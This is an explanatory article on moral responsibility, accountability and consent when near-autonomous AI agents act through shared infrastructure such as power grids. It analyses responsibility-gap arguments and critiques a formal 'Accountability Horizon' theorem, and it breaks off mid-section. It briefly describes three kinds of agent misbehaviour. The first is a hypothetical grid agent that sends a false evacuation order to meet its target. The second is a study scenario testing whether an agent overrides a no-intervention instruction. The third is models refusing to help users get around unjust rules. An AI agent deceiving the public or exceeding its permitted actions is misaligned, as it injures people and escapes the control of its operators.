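# Responsibility and consent when a near-autonomous AI agent acts through shared infrastructure

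## The basic ideas of responsibility and consent for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or machines, without a person choosing each step. The most common use is writing software, but agents also retrieve medical records, trade on financial markets and regulate industrial processes. When an agent acts through infrastructure that many people share, such as a power grid or a hospital's computer network, it can harm people who have never dealt with it, and in a way that no person chose. Such harm raises questions of responsibility (who should answer for it, and in what sense) and consent (whose permission was needed to use the agent, and how anyone could have obtained it). Moral philosophy, medicine and law supply most of the concepts for answering these questions, but those concepts were developed for people and their tools, and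 an agent does not fit neatly into either category.

### Agents and near-autonomy

An AI agent can take actions itself, rather than only producing text for a person to act on. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it run code, call other programs or send messages to other agents. Most current agents run a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it, in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools and produces a command for one of them. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result, and the model then produces the next command. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit, or a person interrupts it.

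Agency comes in degrees. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton describe it along seven dimensions: representing the surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, selecting among them, planning, learning, and doing all of this more or less independently of outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner has several of these capacities to a small degree. They observe that with current AI agents, people mostly set the end goal and the system works out the means. For example, a passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination, and the car determines when to brake. This matters for responsibility because a harm may lie entirely in the means, which nobody specified.

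A near-autonomous agent acts for long stretches without human approval, though people set its goal and can in principle intervene. In practice, a driverless car has no time to consult a human controller before it swerves, and a supervisor with a stop button may not have enough time or information to use it well.

How close current agents come to this depends on the measure. Anthropic reports that the median turn in Claude Code, its programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds, counting from when the agent starts work to when it stops. By January 2026, however, the longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from a threshold of less than 25 minutes three months earlier. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 agents used by OpenAI's research staff completed, without human help, 46 per cent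 of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) adds OpenAI's caution that part of the gain may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. Agents do worse on tasks whose results cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.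 All these figures come from computer work, and the companies' figures concern their own products, so they are poor evidence of how long an agent could safely run a power grid or a hospital ward.

### How an agent becomes part of infrastructure

An AI agent can affect the physical world without a body if it has a credential, a software interface and access to a physical control. A credential is a password, digital key or token that a computer system accepts as proof of authority. A software interface lets one program send requests to another, such as to look up a record or change a setting. If the receiving program controls machinery, a request can open a valve or trip a circuit breaker. An agent with all three is, for practical purposes, a working part of the installation. Requests for missing credentials or access made up 12 per cent of the common reasons Claude Code stopped on its own,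 which suggests that people routinely provide them.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual tool calls by its customers' agents. The riskier groups included calls to retrieve patients' medical records, move containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories and install patches on live web applications. About 73 per cent of all calls appeared to have some human involvement, 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and the company could not tell which actions were simulations. The low share of irreversible actions is less reassuring for infrastructure than it seems, because a grid company can close a breaker an hour after it opened but cannot undo what happened in that hour.

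### An example: the grid and the clinic

In this invented example, an agent balances an electricity grid that serves two countries. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, and a large shortfall can force power stations to disconnect one after another until the whole area loses power. When a major line fails one evening, the agent cuts power to one district within seconds, and the rest of the grid stays up. The cut also takes power from a dialysis clinic in the district, where machines clean the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. No person chose which district to cut off, and nobody had asked the people there for their consent.

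The case involves four kinds of party. The developer, here an AI company, builds the model. The operator, here the company that runs the grid, deploys the model as an agent, connects it to tools and sets its permissions. The user is the person or organisation that gives the agent a task, here the control-room staff who instructed it to keep the grid in balance. An affected party is anyone whose interests the agent's act affects, whether or not they deal with the agent. This includes both the patients and the millions of people elsewhere who kept their power. A single organisation can have several of these roles, as when a developer deploys its own agents.

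Knowledge and control are spread unevenly along this chain. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model but may know nothing about the district. The operator knows the grid but sees little of how the model works internally. The control-room staff see only what their screen shows. The patients know what a power cut would mean for them but have no way to tell the agent.

### What "responsible" can mean

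*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, distinguishes three meanings of "responsible" with the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of lethal toxin. If a fly gets into her eye and she stumbles, breaking the tube and killing her colleagues, she is causally responsible because she played a part in the events, but hardly anyone would condemn her. If she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, which means it is fitting to blame her for the act (or to praise her, had the act been good). Punishment need not follow. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as checking the tube for cracks, and someone who neglects such a duty may deserve blame.

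In the grid case, the agent's command cut the power, but the failed line and the company's decision to install the agent were also causes in the broad sense. Role responsibilities are fairly easy to identify. A grid company ought to know which buildings cannot safely lose supply, and a clinic ought to have a back-up generator. Moral responsibility is contested. In the literature, a responsibility gap is a case where someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for moral responsibility.

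Accountability concerns what happens after the act. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, follow the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) in defining it as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum might be a court, a regulator or a parliamentary committee. On this definition, a company that publishes a frank report on an accident is not accountable if no outside body can question or sanction it. An actor can also be accountable for blameless conduct. The grid company may have to justify the power cut to the energy regulators of both countries even if cutting that district was the best available act. Nguyen and colleagues add that institutions make an actor accountable, much as company law makes someone a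 director, so accountability can fail simply because no institution has set up the relationship.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral blame. Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove fault. If such a rule covered the grid, the company would owe the patients compensation even though each of its employees had acted well. Conversely, a person may deserve blame for something that no law forbids.

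### Control and knowledge

Disputes about moral responsibility are mostly about two conditions. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over what happened. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what could happen.

Philosophers disagree about when the control must exist. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, the philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow require control over a course of events after it has begun, which nobody has over a system that acts and learns on its own. The chapter rejects this requirement with a counterexample. A man who knows he has epilepsy drives off, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control at the moment of the collision, yet most people would hold him responsible, because he weighed the risk and chose to drive. The example is persuasive, but the driver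 had full control when he picked up the keys, so it supports looking for control earlier, not ignoring it. In the grid case, nobody controlled the selection of the district, but people did control whether to install the agent, which breakers it could reach and whether it held a list of protected sites. A stricter standard, meaningful human control, requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its acts trace back to a person who understands it.

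Ignorance is not always an excuse. A driver who runs a red light is responsible for the crash even if she has never heard of the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it. The chapter extends this to machines that learn, whose users cannot predict which accident will happen but can know what kinds may. Anyone who gives an agent power to disconnect districts can foresee that some district will contain people who depend on electricity to stay alive, even if nobody could have predicted that the clinic would be affected. In harder cases, even the kind of harm was unforeseeable, and the chapter concedes that these may leave a gap in responsibility.

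### What consent does

Consent makes an act permissible that would otherwise wrong someone. It is the difference between borrowing a bicycle and stealing it, or between surgery and assault. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), the computer scientist Munindar Singh calls this effect "moral magic", a phrase from legal theory, and cites the legal maxim that explicit consent overrides ordinary prohibitions. But consent does not make an act wise or harmless, and one person's consent does not by itself give permission on behalf of another.

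Permission has this force only under certain conditions, and informed consent, the standard that medicine uses, gathers the main ones together:

- Competence: the person is able to understand the choice and to make it.
- Information: the person has true and relevant beliefs about what will happen, and nobody has misled them.
- Voluntariness: the person agrees without coercion and could refuse.
- Specificity: the permission covers a particular act or range of acts, and nothing beyond it.
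- Power to withdraw: the person can end the permission before the act takes place or while it continues.

Digital services routinely fail to meet these conditions for consent. Singh traces their practice to a 1960s doctrine called "notice and choice", under which a company need only disclose what it does with personal data and ask for agreement. People click to accept because the terms are complex and non-negotiable, which makes their consent less informed and less voluntary. Agents make the conditions even harder to meet. The ability to withdraw consent is of little use when an agent acts within seconds, and it is hard to give specific consent when the agent works out how to do a task only after receiving it.

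In the grid case, the control-room staff delegated authority to the agent. Delegation means giving an agent authority to act on one's behalf within stated limits. Users can delegate only authority they already have, and the staff had no power to consent for the patients. Singh holds that, ideally, everyone whom an agent's act may adversely affect must consent to it. This is reasonable in his example of an agent that posts a group photograph for its user, because the agent can ask the friends in the picture. On a grid, the same rule would let any resident of any district veto an emergency cut, and a veto would lead to the wider blackout.

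One approach is to treat people as having already consented. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that someone who lives under a government tacitly consents to its laws, and one might similarly argue that anyone who takes electricity from a grid accepts its emergency rules. Singh reports the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's objection that such consent is empty because it binds those who agree and those who don't in exactly the same way. The objection has some force for dialysis patients, who cannot do without electricity. Two other mechanisms replace or supplement individual consent. Free, prior and informed consent, a right developed for Indigenous peoples, lets a community agree to or refuse a project before it begins. Contestability gives people a real opportunity to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered and corrected, though usually after the fact.

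Singh connects consent to responsibility through the legal theorist Larry Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing and culpability. A person does wrong by acting without necessary consent, and is culpable if they act without believing that the consent exists. Suppose the residents' agreement was necessary, and the grid company sincerely believed that a clause in their electricity contracts had secured it, although hardly any resident had understood the clause. The company would then have wronged the patients without being culpable on this account. Whether it should have known better falls under the knowledge condition.

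### Personal autonomy and machine autonomy

Writers on consent usually justify it by appeal to personal autonomy, which is a person's ability to govern their own life by weighing reasons and acting on the result. Engineers use the same word for machine autonomy, the ability to run without human intervention, which they can increase by removing approval steps. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes a similar distinction and holds that only the capacity to deliberate and decide counts towards moral responsibility. A grid agent that runs for a month without approval therefore has a great deal of machine autonomy, but the length of the run is no evidence that the agent could fittingly be blamed. Increasing one kind of autonomy also does not increase the other. The patients in the clinic have less say over their own treatment once its completion depends on a system that they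 cannot question or refuse.

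## How harm by an AI agent can seem to leave nobody responsible

When a machine does harm, usually either someone is to blame or it was an accident and nobody deserves blame. A responsibility gap would be a third possibility, where blame seems fitting but there is nobody to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn create such gaps, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons. Some later writers have distinguished several kinds of gap, others have tried to prove mathematically that a gap must arise, and others have denied that there are any. Most of these disputes depend on how much a person must foresee before it is fair to blame them.

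### Matthias's argument

People ordinarily hold the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias argues that this practice breaks down for machines that learn. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control it, which requires being able to predict it.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour while it operates, so its manufacturer does not settle them in advance.
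3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict, even in principle, what the machine will do.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them morally responsible or legally liable.
5. Society must give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept harms that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot assign to anyone.

In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), the philosopher Marc Champagne recounts one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns to shorten waiting times. Its maker might be able to prove that the system will eventually settle on the best pattern of service, but still could not predict what a lift will do in a given situation.

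Step 2 fits current AI agents only loosely. A developer usually fixes a language model's numerical parameters before releasing it, so the model does not rewrite its own rules while it runs the grid. Its behaviour is still hard to predict, because small differences in the input can change the output, and over a long task each action depends on the results of the previous one. This is enough to support step 3, at least as a claim about particular actions.

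The move from step 3 to step 4 is more doubtful. The maker of the lift cannot predict a particular delay, but it can predict that some passengers will wait too long. Matthias must also assume that a person has to foresee the particular event, not just events of that kind. The driver with epilepsy is also a counterexample to this assumption, because he could not have known when a seizure would come.

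### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow asks who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. He considers the people who designed or programmed the weapon, the officer who ordered its use, and the weapon itself.

The designers meant to build a system that selects targets for itself. If they warned the army that it might select wrongly, the army accepted that risk, and Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the designers for the weapon's choices. The officer ordered its use, but the more the weapon decides, the less its decisions reflect the order. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow's conclusion that blaming the officer would sometimes mean holding them "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". Sparrow also rules out holding the weapon responsible,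 because nobody can punish it. He thinks a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong. Matthias, by contrast, considered it unrealistic to give up learning machines.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies that a military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people, so there is no need to find one person who controlled the whole event. This reply applies only partly to the grid. The grid company has a hierarchy, but the developer is outside it, and the two firms have no common superior who could decide which of them should have tested how the agent handles a failed power line.

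### Which conditions fail in the grid case

As first described, the grid case may involve no wrong, because the agent's cut prevented a wider blackout. Suppose instead that cutting off a neighbouring district with no clinic would have worked equally well. A human controller who knew this and still chose the clinic's district would deserve blame. The table below sets out each party's position.

| Party | Control when the agent chose the district | Knowledge of what it would choose | Control at an earlier stage |
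|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (AI company) | None | Knew the model's test results but little about the district | How to train and test the model, and what warnings to give |
| Operator (grid company) | None in practice | Knew the grid and could have known about the clinic, but could not predict the choice | Whether to install the agent, and which breakers it could reach |
| User (control-room staff) | A stop button, with seconds to use it | Knew that a line had failed | What instruction to give |
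| AI agent | Selected the district | May have had data on the clinic, but probably no grasp of why it mattered morally | None |

No human party had both control and knowledge when the agent chose. The company came closest to having knowledge and the staff to having control, but the staff saw the cut only after it had happened. The agent made the selection, but most philosophers deny that current systems are moral agents.

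All three human parties had control earlier, so there is a gap in responsibility only if their earlier decisions were reasonable too. If the company never gave the agent a list of clinics, the company is to blame in the ordinary way. The case is difficult when the developer tested the model well, the company supplied a correct list, the staff gave a sensible instruction, and the agent cut off the clinic anyway.

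### Four gaps, retribution and many hands

Blame is only one of the things that may be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence*, separate four problems, which can occur together or apart:

- A culpability gap is the one that Matthias described: nobody is a fitting target of blame.
- A moral accountability gap opens when people cannot explain their own conduct to one another, because a system they do not understand shaped it. A controller who followed the agent's advice may be unable to tell a patient's family why it seemed right.
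- A public accountability gap concerns institutions. The energy regulator asks why the district lost power, and nobody at the company can say.
- An active responsibility gap comes before any harm, when people do not recognise or act on their duty to prevent it. The developer may assume that the company will protect clinics, while the company assumes that the model already does.

A detailed log of the agent's actions might close the public accountability gap and still leave nobody to blame. Giving each firm clear duties might close the active responsibility gap without making the agent easier to explain.

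The legal scholar John Danaher described a further mismatch, the retribution gap, in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016). People who suffer serious harm often want to see someone punished, but when a robot did the harm, there may be nobody who deserves it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses a similar objection to military robots, called "no appropriate subject of punishment". Unlike a culpability gap, a retribution gap depends partly on psychology. Even if someone proved that nobody was to blame for the power cut, the families might still demand punishment, and a court or company might satisfy them by punishing a junior controller who had done nothing wrong.

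The problem of many hands, which is older than AI, arises when so many people contribute to a harm that nobody can tell how to allocate the responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights that would have alerted the captain. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to establish who was responsible for what, and to what extent. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, even a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame.

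The two problems can overlap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, describe the worry that a corporation can do wrong through many small failings, each too slight to deserve blame. If a slightly outdated map, a slightly vague instruction and a slightly late software update together caused the clinic to lose power, someone who knew about all three might still find nobody to blame.

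### The Accountability Horizon theorem

In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga claimed in *The Accountability Horizon* to have proved that a responsibility gap is unavoidable in some systems. They argue that once AI agents are autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can meet four basic conditions.

Their model represents a group of people and AI agents as a network. An arrow runs from one member to another if the first member's output influences the second. A mixed loop is a chain of arrows that returns to its starting point and includes at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a forecasting agent might advise a balancing agent, which sends proposals to a human controller, who sends corrections back to the forecasting agent.

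The theorem uses two measures of autonomy, each running from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that an agent takes an action its human supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy is the share of the agent's beliefs that nobody could infer from the supervisor's beliefs. Formally, it is 1 − I/H, where H is the entropy of the agent's beliefs (the uncertainty about what they are) and I is the information that the two sets of beliefs share. An agent's compound autonomy is the product of the two measures, so an agent with an executive autonomy of 0.9 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.8 has a compound autonomy of 0.72. The theorem uses *A*, the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a mixed loop.

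Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four conditions for an acceptable division of responsibility:

- Attributability: a party bears a share only if its action made a causal difference to the outcome.
- Foreseeability bound: a party's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given that party's action and what it knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100 per cent.

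The proof concerns an outcome that a mixed loop produces as a whole, such as a power cut caused by repeated adjustments between agents and controllers. By assumption, nobody outside the loop makes a difference to this outcome, so attributability gives outsiders no share. Inside the loop, every member's view of the outcome depends on at least one AI agent whose reasoning is partly hidden. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that no member can give the outcome a probability above 1 − *A*, so the foreseeability bound caps each member's share at 1 − *A*. The shares in a loop of *n* members therefore total at most *n*(1 − *A*), and completeness fails if this maximum is below 1.

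This happens whenever *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of members in the smallest mixed loop. The threshold, which Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon, is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten. The table shows their calculations for two invented systems. In both, the smallest mixed loop has three members.

| System | *A* | Largest share for each member | Largest total for three | Responsibility left over |
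|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital decision support | 0.175 | 0.825 | 2.475 | None |
| Financial trading | 0.621 | 0.379 | 1.137 | None |
| Financial trading, more autonomous | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.900 | 10% |
| Financial trading, much more autonomous | 0.867 | 0.133 | 0.399 | 60% |

Tibebu and Shemtaga add that audits and oversight boards cannot remove the shortfall while *A* stays the same. Better explanations of an agent's reasoning can help, but in their model they do so by reducing the agent's epistemic autonomy. This follows partly from how they define autonomy. If the control-room staff had a new screen showing what the agent had inferred, the agent would count as less autonomous, even if it still cut power without asking anyone.

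### Whether the theorem describes real deployments

A grid agent could run for a month without approval and still have almost no executive autonomy if the staff would have approved nearly everything it did. In a loop of three, *A* passes the threshold only if both measures exceed two-thirds. The agent would therefore have to act outside the approved range more than two-thirds of the time, and a grid company would probably switch it off long before then.

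The theorem also requires a person in the loop. The agent cut off the clinic within seconds, without any controller taking part, so the theorem does not apply to that decision. It would apply, at most, to a slower process in which staff and agents kept responding to each other. The model also assumes that such feedback settles into a single stable state. That assumption can fail in a cascading blackout, where one disconnection leads to another.

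Excluding everyone outside the loop is also unrealistic. The developer decided how to train the agent, and the grid company decided which breakers the agent could operate. Both decisions affected the clinic. An investigator would normally begin with these two firms, but under the theorem they have no share of the responsibility unless they are members of the loop.

The foreseeability bound causes trouble even without AI. If a technician working alone knowingly takes a 1 per cent risk of cutting off a clinic to finish work early, and the clinic loses power, the bound limits her share of the responsibility to 1 per cent. Nobody else contributed, so the other 99 per cent is assigned to no one, although she is plainly to blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that an acceptable division always exists below their threshold, but they assume in their proof that the probabilities available to the loop's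 members add up to at least 1. The technician's case violates that assumption, so they have not shown that the threshold separates systems where responsibility can be fully assigned from those where it cannot.

The main proof also has a gap. The cap of 1 − *A* comes from a limit on how much the members' knowledge helps them predict the outcome, but a common outcome is easy to foresee without special knowledge. Suppose that during a storm the probability of a power cut is between 90 and 95 per cent, depending on what the staff and the agent do. Everyone can be at least 90 per cent sure of a power cut, even if the agent's choices are completely unpredictable. Yet for a highly autonomous agent the formula would put the cap close to zero, as if an unpredictable agent made every outcome improbable.

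Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the formula on 3,000 randomly generated networks and found no exceptions. As they acknowledge, this confirms that their model is internally consistent, but not that it fits real systems. They also did not measure autonomy in any working deployment. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that AI agents create unavoidable gaps in responsibility. It does show that two tempting ideas conflict: that a person's responsibility should never exceed the probability they could foresee, and that the shares of responsibility should always add up to the whole.

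### Whether a gap would matter

The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur, but argues that they are not worrying. As Champagne reports, Königs holds that a gap can arise only when nobody caused the harm through carelessness or malice. An engineer who skipped a safety test is to blame for the resulting harm, however autonomous the machine is. Developers therefore still have an incentive to be careful, and the only harms that can leave nobody responsible are those that happen even though everyone took proper care.

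*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reaches a similar conclusion by asking what blame is for. If blame is meant to prevent a repetition, a programmer may be able to do that by correcting the system, even when there is nobody to punish. If it is meant to affirm the victim's worth, a funeral can also do that. These are reasonable points about punishment, but a correction depends on somebody having the duty to make it, and a funeral does not explain to the families why the dialysis machines stopped.

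Champagne first replies to Königs that a "responsibility gap" is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is, so nobody can consistently accept that one exists and remain indifferent. This settles little, because Königs could call the same situation an absence of responsibility and ask again why it matters. Champagne's second, more substantial reply is that nobody can foresee and limit the harm done by a truly autonomous machine, as Königs wants engineers to do, so its misbehaviour is no evidence that its maker was negligent.

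However, Champagne means autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, in which the machine's decisions have no causal link to its maker's. He also writes that nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions. A grid agent is not autonomous in this sense, because its training, instructions and permissions influence what it does. His reply therefore defends a responsibility gap for possible future machines but gives little reason to think there is one in the grid case.

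Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, denies that there is a gap. He argued in 2021 that practices of responsibility are flexible enough to include new technologies, in part because holding something responsible can mean correcting its future behavior. An AI agent can clearly be corrected. But Tigard's opponents can fairly object that a software update does not tell a family who wronged their relative.

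### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define it as a case where an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. They hold that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and that a person can have a reason to do something only if it is possible. It follows that whenever blame is fitting, someone can assign it, so the two parts of the definition cannot both be true.

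The premise about possibility is open to question. A bankrupt company cannot pay its creditors, but it still seems to have a reason to pay them. A defender of the gap could likewise say that the harm warrants blame that nobody can assign. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also acknowledge useful conceptions of responsibility gaps that do not define them as a shortfall in responsibility.

Their explanation of why people believe in responsibility gaps does not depend on that premise. Sometimes a bad event is an accident, and nobody is to blame. In other cases, someone is indirectly to blame, like a person who sabotages a car that another person later crashes. They use "enablers" to mean those who make an artificial agent's actions possible, including designers, manufacturers and regulators. If engineers were negligent in building a self-driving car, they may be to blame for a crash even though no human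 was driving.

They also criticise Sparrow's comparison with human wrongdoers. A human who did what the weapon did would face a charge, but it does not follow that equal blame must exist somewhere when a machine does it. A machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and people accept that a young child's harmful act may leave nobody to blame. Similarly, in the grid case, a human controller would have deserved blame for choosing the clinic's district, but that does not prove that anyone deserves it when the agent chooses.

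Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a control gap. An agent has one when its actual control over its behaviour falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. In practice, such an agent exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. A grid agent that cannot reliably keep power on at listed clinics has a control gap from the day it starts work, whether or not it ever harms anyone. Its enablers have a duty to close the gap, and technical safeguards or meaningful human control may help.

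This approach makes it possible to find the fault before anyone is hurt. But it depends on knowing which risks are acceptable, and an enabler cannot easily tell whether a risk is within the limit if nobody can estimate it. And if the system met the required standard but failed anyway, the families have no one to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept this result, and count a blameless accident as within the range of acceptable risk, however tragic it is.

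### Too many responsible parties

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that when AI does harm, usually too many people are responsible. He uses "responsible" to mean answerable, so that it is fitting to ask the person to explain and justify their conduct. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

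Kiener's model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks it would be disrespectful for the driver to walk away and say that the death had nothing to do with him. The driver owes the parents an acknowledgement and an account of what he did, even if he can only say that he took every precaution. Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner: when people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason still gives them reason to do the next best thing. The driver aimed to avoid hitting anyone, and since he failed, he can at least answer to those he harmed.

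With AI, many people are in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, a self-driving car's software sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither the software error nor the tyres alone would have caused a crash, but together they do, and the software designer and the owner are each answerable for all of it. In the grid case, the same could be true of the model's trainers, the engineers who connected it to the breakers, the staff who instructed it and the clinic managers responsible for a back-up generator.

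Kiener argues that a person's share of responsibility does not shrink just because more people are involved. He quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who says responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". Two assassins whose bullets would each have been fatal are both fully responsible for the death. If this is right, the completeness condition in the Accountability Horizon theorem is mistaken, because there is no fixed total for the shares to reach. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves appeal to a legal rule under which each of several defendants can be fully liable for an indivisible harm, which fits Zimmerman's view better than theirs.

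An abundance of responsibility is difficult to handle in practice, however, because no family or court can question everyone who contributed to an AI agent, and Kiener thinks singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Voluntary acceptance of responsibility could resolve this, since holding people to what they have accepted does not wrong them.

Critics can object that Matthias and Sparrow said culpability was missing, not answerability. A controller can explain her conduct fully and still be blameless, so the culpability gap remains. Kiener replies that a fair system of answerability might remove the need for blame unless an inquiry finds fault. That may satisfy a family that mainly wants an explanation, but it is less likely to satisfy one that believes a relative died because of wrongdoing.

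### What each side must show about foreseeability

A harm can be foreseeable in general terms but not in its exact details, as the power cut at the clinic was. Matthias's argument works only if responsibility requires foreseeing the exact details. That standard is too generous to people who take risks, as the case of the technician who risked the clinic's power supply shows.

Responsibility is harder to assign when even the kind of harm is unexpected. Suppose the company connects the agent to a public warning system so that it can announce power cuts. When supply runs short, the agent sends a false evacuation order to a district, because empty buildings use less electricity. Several people are injured in the rush to leave. The company had prepared for the agent to choose the wrong power cuts, but had never considered that it might send a false alarm.

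Anyone who claims there is a responsibility gap here must show that a careful company could not have anticipated this kind of misuse, and that it was reasonable to connect the agent to the warning system despite that ignorance. Showing that nobody predicted the order is not enough. It is also hard to show that the connection was reasonable, because a company that cannot say what an agent might do with a tool has a reason to withhold the tool, or to require a person's approval each time the agent uses it.

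Those who deny that there is a responsibility gap have to describe the foreseeable harm precisely enough for someone to have guarded against it. "The agent may misuse the warning system to meet its target" is precise enough, because someone could guard against that by checking every message before it goes out. "Something may go wrong" is too vague, and blaming people on that basis would amount to strict liability. Kiener's account has a similar problem. It makes people answerable only for types of harm they had an obligation to guard against, and it is unclear how anyone could have that obligation for a type of harm nobody could imagine. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks need a way to set an acceptable level of risk when the probabilities are unknown.

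What counts as foreseeable also changes over time. After one false evacuation order becomes public, other grid companies ought to know that another could happen, and any that ignore the danger have no excuse. This kind of responsibility gap can therefore close after the first few incidents, but only if someone investigates them and publishes the findings.

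## Whether the AI agent itself can be held responsible

If the AI agent in the grid case could be morally responsible for selecting the clinic's district, there would be no culpability gap, even if the people around it could foresee very little. Philosophers who deny that it could be responsible disagree about which capacity it lacks. Others think a society can give an agent legal duties for practical reasons, regardless of its capacities.

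### The capacities that responsibility requires

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an act if the process behind it responded to reasons and was the person's own. To respond to reasons, the person must recognise them, including moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand, and must be able to act on them. Fischer and Ravizza set a low standard for the ability to act on reasons, because a high one would excuse everyone who gives in to temptation. The process is a person's own if they see themselves as the source of their conduct and accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for it. Someone acting under hypnosis might respond to reasons and still fail this condition.

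A responsible party must also be an appropriate target of blame or sanction. When we blame wrongdoers, we demand that they recognise the wrong, answer for it and act differently, which makes sense only if they can understand the demand.

### Whether current agents respond to moral reasons

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them. Language models do much better on the first.

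Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined a test that scored models' free-form answers to moral dilemmas against marking schemes written by philosophers. Three leading models had scored only about 70 per cent. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the marking schemes themselves. On 100 dilemmas, the leading models' schemes covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included, according to an automated judge. But a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached 81 per cent, so listing considerations may be fairly easy, and it does not require weighing them.

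Irrelevant detail may impair models' moral reasoning less than it used to. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticised earlier tests for using stories that already highlighted the morally important facts. When they added distracting detail to their own twelve cases, the models did worse relative to people. Lazar, a co-author of that study, reports that such detail had little effect in a later test with 1,000 cases. He also describes a persistent weakness in many models, which refuse to help users get around a rule even when the rule is absurd or unjust.

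The most relevant evidence on conduct comes from *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), which placed nine models in three scripted scenes, each ending in a choice between two actions. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions forbid it to intervene without a manager's approval, but an engineer asks it to enter the code that would stop the leak. The researchers described the harm at five levels of severity, worded each version in five morally equivalent ways, and ran each combination 100 times.

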